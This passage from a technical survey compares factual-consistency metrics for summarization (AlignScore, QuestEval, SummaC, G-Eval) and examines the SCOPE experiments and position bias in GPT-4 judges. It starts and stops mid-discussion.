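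AlignScore compromises by using larger pieces of the article. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes the metric as cutting the article into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages these. This is the SummaC-ZS formula with chunks in place of article sentences, but the underlying model is different. It was trained on 4.7 million examples covering seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification.

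Small changes to a sentence can still make AlignScore give it the wrong score. One passage says that the Blue Ridge Mountains reach about 2,000 ft. A sentence giving their typical elevation as "2,000 ft" scores 0.98, but the same sentence with "2000 ft" scores 0.02. A sentence that calls Archduchess Marie Louise "Mari Louze" scores 0.97. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to motivate their own metric, so the examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

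### QuestEval: asking questions of both texts

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, generate questions from both the summary and the article. For precision, one model takes the names and nouns in the summary $S$ as answers and writes a question for each. A second model tries each question on the summary, and the metric drops the question if the answer comes back wrong. The second model then answers the remaining questions from the article $D$:

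$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|Q(S)|}\sum_{(q,r)\in Q(S)} \text{F1}\big(A(D,q),\,r\big)$$

Here $Q(S)$ is the set of questions $q$ with their answers $r$ in the summary, and $A(D,q)$ is the answer from the article. Although the metric uses two neural models, it still compares the two answers by word overlap, measured with F1, so "ACL" gets no credit against "Association for Computational Linguistics".

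Recall uses questions from the article and measures how confident the model is that the summary contains an answer, giving more weight to questions that a human summary would likely cover. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Scialom and colleagues compared the metrics with human consistency ratings of individual summaries from SummEval (CNN/Daily Mail) and of 239 XSum summaries. The table gives Pearson correlations. ROUGE and BERTScore were computed with one reference summary per article.

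| Metric | SummEval | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| BERTScore | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| QuestEval | 0.420 | 0.290 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 0.465 | 0.327 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0.305 | 0.139 |

Even with eleven references per article, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore reached only 0.181 and 0.203 on SummEval. The precision half of QuestEval does better than the full metric on both sets, as expected if omitting information does not make a summary unfaithful. It therefore makes sense to leave out the recall half when measuring faithfulness alone.

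### Turning human judgements into yes or no

Each benchmark collected its labels differently, and the conversion to yes or no affects the results more than one might think.

*SummEval* (2020) had five crowd workers and three experts rate CNN/Daily Mail summaries. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, which rose to 0.71 after the experts did a second round. The two groups' ratings did not correlate, so the crowd workers' higher initial agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Laban and colleagues, like *TRUE*, count a summary as consistent only if every expert gave it a 5, and 91% of their SummEval summaries meet that standard.

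FRANK contains both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum summaries. Three crowd workers checked each summary for seven types of error, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.53. Laban and colleagues count a summary as consistent if a majority of the workers found no error, which makes 33% of the summaries consistent. One worker's objection is enough to make a summary inconsistent under the rule used for SummEval, but not under this one.

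The XSum study shows how much such rules matter. Maynez and colleagues counted about 23% of the 2,500 summaries as faithful. Laban and colleagues counted only 10% as consistent in their version of the same annotations, presumably because they did not require all three annotators to mark the same word.

*TRUE* includes FRANK, SummEval, the XSum study and two smaller sets of news summaries among its eleven datasets. The others cover dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification. Wang and colleagues retested the metrics on it. They left three datasets that overlap with training data out of the averages, which were ROC AUCs of 0.82 for AlignScore, 0.79 for SummaC-Conv and 0.71 for QuestEval. AlignScore scored higher than SummaC-Conv on the XSum study (0.78 to 0.67) but lower on SummEval (0.71 to 0.79).

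In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine sets of labelled CNN/Daily Mail and XSum summaries into AggreFact. While removing duplicates, they found 100 summaries with conflicting labels in different sets, 98 of them in both FRANK and the XSum study. They resolved the conflicts themselves.

Tang and colleagues also stopped treating omissions as inconsistencies in Polytope, a set in which annotators marked both omissions and unsupported statements. Laban and colleagues had counted them, which left fewer than 7% of Polytope's summaries consistent. That choice probably explains why Polytope was the only one of Laban and colleagues' six test sets on which QuestEval clearly beat both versions of SummaC (70.3% against 62.7% for the better one). QuestEval's recall half penalizes omissions, which helps when omissions are labeled as inconsistencies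 but hurts on the other sets.

### A lead that shrinks on newer systems

SummaC-Conv had an average balanced accuracy of 74.4% over those six sets, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS, 69.4% for QuestEval and 62.8% for FactCC. It was also faster than QuestEval, checking 433 documents a minute compared with 23.

Tang and colleagues tested whether these gains hold for better summarizers. They divided the summaries into those from older systems, such as a 2017 network that could copy words from the article, and those from newer systems, such as BART, PEGASUS and T5. The older systems produced 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries, so they dominate any overall average. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent and includes QAFactEval, another question-answering metric.

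| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail, older | CNN/Daily Mail, newer | XSum, older | XSum, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

QAFactEval leads QuestEval by 15 points on older CNN/Daily Mail summaries but trails it by 2 on newer ones. SummaC-Conv's lead over QuestEval halves. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to the older systems' obvious errors, such as repetition, which are easier to detect. There is no such decline on XSum, perhaps because the metrics were never very good on it.

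Even SummaC-Conv's remaining lead depends on the choice of cut-off between consistent and inconsistent summaries. The figures above use a separate cut-off for each dataset. With a single cut-off for all newer CNN/Daily Mail summaries, QuestEval comes first at 70.2% and SummaC-Conv comes last of the five trained metrics at 61.0%, each plus or minus 3 or 4 points. The single cut-off is the more realistic test, because someone scoring summaries from a new source has no labelled data for setting a separate one.

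*FIZZ* (2024) tested AlignScore in the same way. AlignScore scored 62.5% on newer CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 69.6% on newer XSum ones. Its 66.1% average was only slightly above QuestEval's 64.9%, a much smaller gap than on *TRUE*.

### The copying objection

A CNN article reports that police cannot yet extradite Nyia Parler, the mother of a quadriplegic man left in the woods for days. One system's summary begins "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods for days". The summary confuses the mother with her son, but a metric that rewards copied wording would give it a high score because nearly every word comes from the article.

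*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) argues that trained metrics do something close to this. It measures copying by *coverage*, the share of a summary's words that appear in the article, and *density*, the average length of the passages copied from the article. Neither can separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one with the same overlap. Using SummEval's ratings, the paper compares both measures with FactCC and with DAE, a metric that checks whether the article entails each grammatical link between words in the summary.

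| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

DAE and FactCC both correlate more strongly with copying than with human judgement. Density, which measures copying, matched the human ratings on its own about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

The same thing happens when the metrics rank systems. Durmus and colleagues counted how often each measure put a pair of systems in the same order as the human ratings. Density matched the human order for 81% of pairs, DAE for 80% and FactCC for 79%. They then kept only systems with high human ratings for faithfulness and low density, a group that included the best systems of the time. Among these, density matched the human order for 40% of pairs, and DAE and FactCC for 38% each, all below the 50% expected by chance.

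Durmus and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence. They trained a FactCC-style model with a second component that predicts density from the model's internal representation, and adjusted the representation to make that prediction fail. Correlation with density fell to 0.28, and the new metric ordered 85% of all pairs and 59% of pairs in the difficult group correctly. Without the second component, the same model ordered only 28% of the difficult pairs correctly, so the improvement seems to come from removing information about copying. Still, 59% accuracy is a weak basis for choosing between two good systems.

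Copying does make summaries more faithful. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) trained four versions of BART on examples with different amounts of copying and asked crowd workers whether the summaries were faithful. On Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, the version that copied least had 50% coverage and 72% faithfulness, while the version that copied most had 87% coverage and 89% faithfulness. A metric that rises with copying is therefore often right, and its correlation with copying doesn't by itself prove that it is flawed. Durmus and colleagues' result for the difficult group is stronger evidence, because copying varies little there and the metrics' scores have to depend on something else.

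Ladhak and colleagues use the four versions as a control. A new system counts as an improvement only if it is more faithful than a plain BART model that copies equally often. The control figures below are linearly interpolated between the two nearest versions.

| System (Gigaword) | Coverage (%) | Faithful (%) | Control at the same coverage (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all examples | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
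| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Training guided by DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation, which drops training examples that the model finds hard to predict, and training guided by DAE both appear to improve faithfulness by 3 or 4 points over ordinary BART, but neither beats the control. With only 200 articles, their small deficits against the control mean little, but the results show no gain beyond what more copying would give. The selector does better, using a version of FactCC retrained on human labels to choose the least copied summary that still seems faithful. The human labels were important because FactCC's original training did not transfer well to this task.

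Durmus and colleagues did not test SummaC, AlignScore or QuestEval, which might depend less on copying. AggreFact gives some reason to doubt this, because SummaC and QuestEval both needed lower cut-offs on XSum than on CNN/Daily Mail. Tang and colleagues connect the lower cut-offs with XSum's freer wording, and even faithful XSum summaries tend to score low.

### Adapting entailment models

Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, defend entailment models and make three changes to a fairly small one:

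1. They add irrelevant conversational phrases to the training examples without changing the labels, so that the model learns to ignore remarks like "I love American pancakes".
2. They subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment.
3. They run the model 15 times with random parts switched off, and average the results.

The second change, subtracting the contradiction probability, separates faithful texts that the model cannot confirm from texts that conflict with the source. Entailment probability alone can be near zero for both. The unmodified model gave about 2,700 faithful texts in *TRUE* an entailment probability near zero, but it labelled almost all of them neutral. Nearly all the texts it labelled contradictory were unfaithful.

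The changes raised the average ROC AUC on nine *TRUE* datasets from 0.798 to 0.832, which is higher than the 0.815 of a model with about 30 times as many parameters (11 billion). They also reduced the model's dependence on one surface feature, the word "I". In one dialogue collection, this word had almost no correlation with human labels (−0.03), but its correlation was −0.32 with the original model's scores and −0.19 with the adapted model's.

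This only partly answers the objection about surface features, and it mostly concerns dialogue. The adapted model averaged 0.795 across the five sets of news summaries, up from 0.777 but slightly below SummaC-ZS (0.802) and well below the large model (0.827). It did not improve on the XSum study, where subtracting the contradiction score could hardly help because most errors add something that the article neither supports nor contradicts. Steen and colleagues did not measure the effect of copying.

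### How the metrics have fared since

A newer benchmark, SummEdits, indirectly tests whether metrics depend on copying. GPT-3.5 Turbo introduced errors into consistent summaries, so the consistent and inconsistent versions should contain similar amounts of copied text. On the news portion, Wang and colleagues report a ROC AUC of 0.61 for SummaC-Conv and 0.65 for QuestEval, not far above guessing. AlignScore and QAFactEval both reached 0.81. Evidently, not all entailment or question-answering metrics share this weakness, although errors introduced by editing may be easier to judge than those a large language model makes naturally.

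Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed more than 40 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that poor alignment with human judgement and limited robustness are still among the main limitations of faithfulness evaluation. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) points out that most earlier work used short texts, whereas a summary of a long report may draw on facts thousands of tokens apart. SummaC compares pairs of sentences and AlignScore uses 350-token chunks, so neither can combine such facts.

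The three families of metrics are still in use. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes similarity, question answering and entailment as the main types. It cites a 2024 finding that similarity metrics come closer to the other two when they compare a summary with the article instead of a reference summary. Similarity to the article is close to a measure of copying, so the smaller gap may reflect a weakness that all three types share.

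## One pair of systems judged by metrics, GPT-4 and people: the SCOPE experiments

Most tests of faithfulness measures check how well each metric matches human labels. Duong and colleagues were trying to improve a system, and to show that they had, they used automatic metrics, GPT-4 and human annotators to judge the same two systems. Their paper is therefore also a small test of whether the three kinds of judgement agree.

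One of the systems is a language model trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to reproduce a dataset's reference texts. The other, SCOPE, is first trained this way on only half of the training data. For each source in the other half, it generates a deliberately bad text one token at a time, taking each token at random from either the fine-tuned model or the original model, which doesn't see the source. In the main experiment, each model supplied about half of the tokens. These texts are fairly fluent but partly unsupported by the source. For example, given a table in which Daniel Henry Chamberlain became governor of South Carolina in 1874, one text gives the start of his term as "December 18, 1974". A last round of training teaches the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference text to the bad one.

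### The verdicts on ToTTo

ToTTo is a collection of Wikipedia tables with some cells highlighted, and the task is to describe those cells in a sentence. Both systems in the main comparison use Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023. The metrics are the NLI score, which penalises both omissions and additions, and the recall component of PARENT.

| Metric | SFT | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| NLI score | 46.42 | 51.88 |
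| PARENT recall | 80.55 | 86.11 |

| Judge | SCOPE more faithful | Tie | SFT more faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 47.3% | 17.7% |
| Five annotators (125 pairs) | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

SCOPE does better on all four measures. Duong and colleagues say the human results "closely match" GPT-4's and take this as further support for their approach.

### What GPT-4 and the annotators had to do

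The prompt tells GPT-4 that it is a judge in a "data-to-text competition". It gives the table and two texts, labelled A and B, and asks which is more faithful. It defines a text as faithful if a reader can infer every piece of information in it directly from the data. GPT-4 answers "A", "B" or "Tie". The two texts appear in random order, so a preference for one position can't systematically help one system. The prompts for summaries are nearly the same, with an article or a conversation in place of the table.

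The annotators were European volunteers, all fluent in English. Each had a different set of 25 tables, again with the texts in random order. Duong and colleagues told them to consider only faithfulness, so that a true detail would count against a text if the table didn't contain it. People may not be able to ignore everything else, though. The written instructions also include a rule that a description should not omit information, which makes the question slightly less clear. GPT-4's prompt has no such rule, but GPT-4 had to choose the text that "more accurately reflects" the data, and a judge could take that to include completeness.

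### How close is the match?

The overall rates are certainly close. With 125 pairs, the annotators' 40.0% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and GPT-4's 35.0% is well inside it. But these rates don't show whether GPT-4 and the annotators preferred the same texts. If their verdicts on each pair had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on

$$0.350 \times 0.400 + 0.473 \times 0.448 + 0.177 \times 0.152 = 0.38$$

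or 38% of pairs. The most they could agree on, given these rates, is the sum of the smaller figure in each column, 0.350 + 0.448 + 0.152, which is 95%. The least is 0%. Cohen's kappa could therefore be anything from −0.61 to 0.92.

GPT-4 and the annotators also judged different sets of pairs. The paper's significance test implies that GPT-4 judged about 7,700 pairs, of which the annotators saw at most 125. GPT-4's verdicts on that subset would have settled the question, but Duong and colleagues don't report them separately.

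It is also impossible to know what level of agreement would be good, because only one annotator saw each pair. If two annotators would have agreed on 70% of pairs, it would be unfair to expect much more from GPT-4. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons between chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. But those people were choosing the better answer overall, not the one with more support in a source.

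The annotators preferred SCOPE by 50 wins to 19, which is good evidence that it improved ToTTo descriptions. The human study is weak evidence that GPT-4 can replace the annotators, because it compares only one pair of systems and a judge guessing at random would have picked SCOPE half the time.

### Two rules for ties

The annotators and GPT-4 also had different rules for ties. The annotators had to call a tie whenever both texts contained an error, however unequal the errors were, while GPT-4 was supposed to call one only if the texts were equally faithful. For example, if one text invents a date and the other invents a date, a name and a place, the annotators should call a tie, but GPT-4 should prefer the first.

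The annotators' rule actually makes their result more informative than a normal preference. When SCOPE wins, its text is faithful and the SFT text is not. In a tie, the texts are either both faithful or both unfaithful, so ties add equally to the two systems' totals. The difference between the systems' shares of faithful texts is therefore

$$40.0\% - 15.2\% = 24.8 \text{ points}$$

Depending on how many ties were between two faithful texts, SCOPE's share of faithful texts could be from 40.0% to 84.8%, and SFT's from 15.2% to 60.0%. GPT-4's margin of 17.3 points can't be read as the difference between these shares, since GPT-4 may have given some wins to the less bad of two unfaithful texts.

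If GPT-4 and the annotators noticed the same errors, the annotators should have called more ties than GPT-4, but they called slightly fewer. This could be chance, or GPT-4 may have called some ties because it missed the errors in one of the texts. Some annotators may also have broken their own rule by sometimes picking the less bad text when both had errors. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, a margin of 24.8 points would imply at least 47% ties, and more if difficult tables caused errors in both systems. The observed 44.8% is consistent with annotators breaking the rule, but it is too close to 47% to prove it.

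GPT-4 doesn't seem to have followed its rule strictly either. The paper prints random examples of pairs in which GPT-4 preferred SCOPE's output. In one from WebNLG, the data list the Theatre of Eternal Music as an "associated band/associated musical artist" of the Velvet Underground. The SFT sentence faithfully says that the Velvet Underground is associated with the Theatre of Eternal Music. SCOPE's sentence is the same except that it calls the Theatre a band, which the data don't specify. In a ToTTo example, both sentences say that the hurler Brian Corcoran was the championship's top scorer with 0-44, but only SCOPE's names the championship and the year. The data support both equally, so GPT-4 presumably preferred SCOPE's for being more complete. These examples don't show how often this happened, but they suggest that the similar tie rates are partly a coincidence.

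### The other six datasets

GPT-4 also compared SCOPE with SFT on three more data-to-text datasets and three summarization datasets. FeTaQA contains questions about Wikipedia tables, SAMSum contains chat conversations, and PubMed contains medical articles. No humans judged the outputs on these six datasets. The metric in the table is the NLI score for the first four datasets and AlignScore for the last three.

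| Dataset | Change in metric | SCOPE wins (%) | Ties (%) | SFT wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | +5.5 | 35.0 | 47.3 | 17.7 |
| FeTaQA | +3.9 | 30.0 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| WebNLG | +4.1 | 29.9 | 55.9 | 14.2 |
| E2E | +2.0 | 11.0 | 84.8 | 4.2 |
| SAMSum | +3.0 | 58.1 | 8.4 | 33.5 |
| XSum | +8.9 | 61.0 | 2.6 | 36.3 |
| PubMed (corrected) | +11.3 | 74.5 | 2.7 | 22.7 |

The PubMed row needs correcting because the published version almost certainly has ties and losses the wrong way round. It gives 22.75% ties and 2.75% losses. The paper's significance test ignores ties and uses only the number of wins *W* and losses *L*:

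$$\chi^2 = \frac{(W-L)^2}{W+L}$$

The reported p-value for PubMed, 3.9 × 10⁻⁴¹, fits 488 wins and 149 losses among 655 articles, which would give a χ² of about 180. With only 18 losses, χ² would be about 437 and the p-value around 10⁻⁹⁶. SCOPE's lead on PubMed is therefore about 52 points instead of 72, which is still its largest.

GPT-4 and the metrics give the same winner on all seven datasets but differ on the size of the win. GPT-4's margin is 24.7 points on both SAMSum and XSum, although AlignScore rises about three times as much on XSum. The NLI score rises by about 4 points on both FeTaQA and WebNLG, but GPT-4's margin is 5.5 points on FeTaQA and 15.6 on WebNLG. The FeTaQA margin is probably not due to chance (p ≈ 0.001), but it amounts to winning 55% of the pairs that were not ties.

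Metrics and GPT-4 also agree less reliably on the winner when the systems are closer together. Duong and colleagues compared four other methods with SFT in the same way. In all 16 comparisons on the four data-to-text collections, the NLI score changes by less than 0.7 points. GPT-4's preference matches the direction of that change in 7 of the 16, which is no better than chance. On WebNLG, for example, CLIFF raises the NLI score slightly, but GPT-4 prefers SFT more often than CLIFF. Deutsch and colleagues found much the same for ROUGE with pairs of similar summarizers. AlignScore does better on SAMSum and XSum, where it matches GPT-4's direction in 7 of 8 comparisons.

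### Where the metrics disagree

On XSum, SCOPE raises AlignScore from 56.25 to 65.10 but lowers ROUGE-L from 34.92 to 27.58. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that a summary shares, in order, with the reference. Most of XSum's references, which are the BBC's own summaries, are unfaithful to their articles. A model that becomes more faithful will therefore probably move away from them and score lower on ROUGE-L, though a drop like this would normally suggest a worse system.

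A side experiment in the paper supports this. Duong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and had it summarize XSum articles. It reached an AlignScore of 84.70 but a ROUGE-L of only 19.46. This model never trained on XSum's references, yet it scored much higher for faithfulness than either of the models that did. SFT on XSum is a very easy baseline to beat, since training on its references more or less teaches the model to add details that aren't in the article.

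The printed XSum examples show that a summary can score much higher on AlignScore and still contain errors. One article reports that a Danish footballer called Fischer is moving from Ajax to Middlesbrough. The SFT summary names the wrong player, Nicklas Bendtner, and scores 0.4 out of 100. SCOPE's summary calls the player "Nicky Fischer" and says that the fee was undisclosed. It scores 82.65, although the article as printed doesn't give his first name or mention a fee. GPT-4 was right to prefer SCOPE's summary, because naming the wrong player is a much worse error. Under the annotators' rule, however, the pair would count as a tie because both summaries are unfaithful.

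The two data-to-text metrics can also contradict each other, as they do on E2E. With the larger Llama-2-13B, SCOPE lowers the NLI score from 93.39 to 91.61 but raises PARENT recall from 86.42 to 87.37. Both changes are statistically significant (p = 0.01 and 0.001). There was no GPT-4 comparison for the 13B model to help settle the disagreement.

The paper doesn't explain the conflict, but PARENT recall seems the less trustworthy of the two because it rewards repeating the table's exact words and ignores anything a text adds. For a restaurant with a price range of £20–25, the SFT model wrote "moderately priced" and SCOPE wrote out the figures. PARENT recall doesn't count "moderately priced" as covering that cell, although it is a reasonable description. Guigue (2025), in *LLMs and Faithfulness*, a talk by one of SCOPE's authors, lists lack of reliability as a drawback of PARENT. The talk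 also criticises model judges for being a black box and NLI for the amount of computation it needs.

### Quoting the source

Duong and colleagues note that SCOPE tends to quote parts of the article directly when it summarizes XSum. One article is about Bristol City manager Johnson after a defeat. The SFT summary says he is "ashamed" of his side's form after they lost 2–0 at Nottingham Forest. It reads well, but the article doesn't give the score. SCOPE's summary says the manager "hurts" to be "ashamed" of his side's "horrendous" run, which is barely grammatical but takes all three quoted words from the article. AlignScore gives the SFT summary 4.0 and SCOPE's 86.5.

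The copying objection applies here. The paper also reports FactCC, one of the metrics that Durmus and colleagues criticised for tracking copying. SCOPE's gains are probably real, but a simpler method that encouraged copying might have achieved as much. The paper has no control like Ladhak and colleagues' plain models, and it does not report how much SCOPE copies.

Duong and colleagues found another weakness of AlignScore when they checked the bad texts that SCOPE trains on. As they took more tokens from the model that can't see the article, the texts became less related to the article and eventually had nothing to do with it. AlignScore fell at first, rose slightly, and then levelled off above zero, when it should have fallen towards zero. They suspect that nobody had tested the metric on completely irrelevant text. This hardly affects the comparison of SCOPE with SFT, since both produce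 text about the right article. But a score of 65 can't be read as "65% faithful", because even completely irrelevant text scores above zero.

### Tuning on the metric that is reported

Duong and colleagues used the NLI score and AlignScore on validation data to choose the share of random tokens for SCOPE, the settings of the rival methods, and which version of the SFT model to keep. They then reported the same metrics on the test data, so a setting that exploited a quirk of AlignScore would score well on both.

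The effect is probably small, because SCOPE's share of random tokens came from a narrow range (0.4 to 0.6), all the other methods had the same advantage, and the metrics weren't used in training. Metrics that weren't used in tuning also improved. On XSum, FactCC rose from 74.63 to 89.05 and the question-answering metric QuestEval from 31.99 to 38.76.

Another group, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), provides some further evidence in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*. They trained newer models on XSum with SCOPE and scored the summaries with MiniCheck, a model that checks whether a document supports a statement. Under the strict rule, the share of faithful summaries rose from 64.2% to 70.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 63.4% to 68.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The baselines were the original instruction-following models, not models trained with SFT on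 XSum. Judging by the Alpaca experiment, the original models are harder to beat, which makes the result more impressive.

Copying remains a concern with MiniCheck, however. When Si and colleagues trained a version of their system only on short answers, it learned to paste pieces of the source instead of writing full responses. They considered the faithfulness score meaningless for this version and left it out of their results. GPT-4o rated the quality of its responses at 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the full method.

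### Position bias

Putting the texts in random order keeps position bias from skewing an overall win rate, but any single verdict can still be biased. Zheng and colleagues had language models judge pairs of very similar chatbot answers, then judge the same pairs in reverse order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%.

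These are old models, and the test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. But *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) still found systematic order effects when GPT-4o-mini compared SummEval summaries. The *DIAL* paper (2026), which proposes a method for correcting the bias with a limited number of human comparisons, reports that the effect varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect is strongest when the two texts are close in quality, as many pairs in the SCOPE experiments are, since both systems start from the same model and use the same data.

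Zheng and colleagues recommend the more cautious method of asking twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. Everything else counts as a tie. If GPT-4's verdict depended on the order for 30% of the XSum pairs, random ordering would record half of these as wins for SCOPE and half as losses.

| XSum | SCOPE wins (%) | Ties (%) | SFT wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (reported) | 61 | 3 | 36 |
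| Both orders (if 30% of verdicts flip) | 46 | 33 | 21 |

The margin is 25 points either way, so the conclusion about the systems holds. But the 3% of ties on XSum shows only that GPT-4 rarely called a tie. The reported figures would wrongly suggest that it could nearly always tell which summary was more faithful.

Zhang and colleagues give a simple model of why a single pair needs both orders. Let $\theta$ be the judge's real preference for text A over text B, and $\beta$ its preference for whichever text comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

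$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \quad \text{(A first)}, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta \quad \text{(B first)}$$

With only one order, there is no way to separate $\theta$ from $\beta$. With both,

$$\theta = \frac{\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BA}}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ell_{AB}-\ell_{BA}}{4}$$

If a judge chooses A over B 80% of the time when A comes first but only 50% of the time when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0. The real preference $2\theta$ is then 0.69, so the judge would choose A 67% of the time if order had no effect.

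Zhang and colleagues also prove that a forced choice hides ties completely. If a judge has to pick a winner and picks A 60% of the time, it might prefer A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, or it might prefer A in 30%, B in 20%, and neither in the rest. SCOPE's prompt avoids this problem by allowing ties.

The prompt asks only for the verdict, which may be another advantage. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that pairwise judges had fewer cases of extreme position bias when they didn't write out their reasoning first.

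### Judging texts in pairs or one at a time

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should compare two texts or rate each one alone. *CalibraEval* (2024) cites two earlier studies in which pairwise comparison came closer to human assessment than scoring did. Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores can miss subtle differences, though comparing every pair requires a large number of comparisons when there are many systems.

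*The Comparative Trap* (2024) argues that comparing texts in pairs can magnify a judge's preference for irrelevant features, based on tests of five judges, including GPT-4, on ordinary and deliberately misleading pairs. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) similarly found that systems could win comparisons with worse texts by adding such features, and that separate scores were harder to manipulate. SCOPE's quotation marks and copied figures could conceivably sway a judge looking for signs of support in the same way, but nobody has checked.

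Direct comparison can also produce a winner when there is hardly any difference between two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer in a pair separately on a ten-point scale. The average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither was statistically significant. Yet the same models picked winners when they compared the answers directly, and often picked a different one when the comparison was repeated.

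But scoring one text at a time has its own position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges choose a score from a written list, the order of the options influences their choice. The paper's remedy is to vary the order and average the results, much as one would swap the two texts in a pairwise comparison.

Most of this research is about which answer is better in general, and the wording of the question can matter more than the format. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* trained summarizers in a similar way to SCOPE, but asked a small GPT-4o model to weigh factuality together with informativeness, coherence and legibility. The judge preferred the summaries from ordinary fine-tuning. SCOPE might well have lost on XSum too if GPT-4 had been allowed to penalize the sentence about the Bristol City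 manager.

Judging each text alone seems better for faithfulness under the strict rule, because a text's faithfulness doesn't depend on what another system wrote. If GPT-4 had answered yes or no for each ToTTo text, Duong and colleagues could have worked out wins, ties and losses by the same rule as the annotators. They would also have learned what share of each system's texts GPT-4 judged faithful, which pairwise comparisons can't show.

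## Summaries by large language models: where trained metrics and model judges part

Large language models make subtler mistakes than older summarizers like BART, so a metric that works on older summaries may fail on theirs. The two main ways to check these newer summaries are to have another large model judge each summary on its own or to train a small model for the job. In 2024 the two methods were almost equally accurate on average, but they give quite different results on difficult summaries.

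### G-Eval

An early recipe for pointwise judgement comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*. It has three steps:

1. A prompt tells the judge that it will rate a summary of a news article, and defines one quality, such as consistency, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The judge turns this definition into a list of steps, such as reading the article, comparing the summary with it and choosing a score. The steps become part of the prompt.
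3. The judge reads the article and the summary and fills in a form with a score and nothing else.

Judges tend to give the same whole number to most summaries, which produces many ties. G-Eval therefore averages the possible scores, weighting each score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

GPT-4's output probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for a score 20 times and used the share of each score as its probability. If 14 of the scores were 5, four were 4 and two were 3, the final score would be their average, 4.6.

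On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.507 with human consistency ratings. This was the best result in the paper, ahead of 0.446 for UniEval, a small trained model, and 0.160 for ROUGE-1. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the correlation was 0.386. The weighting and the written steps contributed little, since GPT-4's correlation was still 0.501 without the weighting and 0.493 without the steps. Removing the description from the prompt had a larger effect, lowering the correlation to 0.421.

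The weighting can also go wrong with other models. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) ran G-Eval's prompts on 1,600 SummEval summaries with seven models. In 44,800 attempts, the most probable token at the scored position was never one of the permitted scores, so the method weighted answers that the models were not about to output. The resulting correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63. Putting a space before each number gave every summary the same score, because all the options then began with the same token.

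It is also unclear whether GPT-4 is a lenient or strict judge. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries by one system full marks for consistency, so no correlation could be calculated. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), it was much harsher than the human raters, who mostly gave 4 or 5. That study asked for several scores in one answer, and GPT-4's consistency score depended too much on the coherence score it had just given. Pointwise scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge and prompt.

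### MiniCheck

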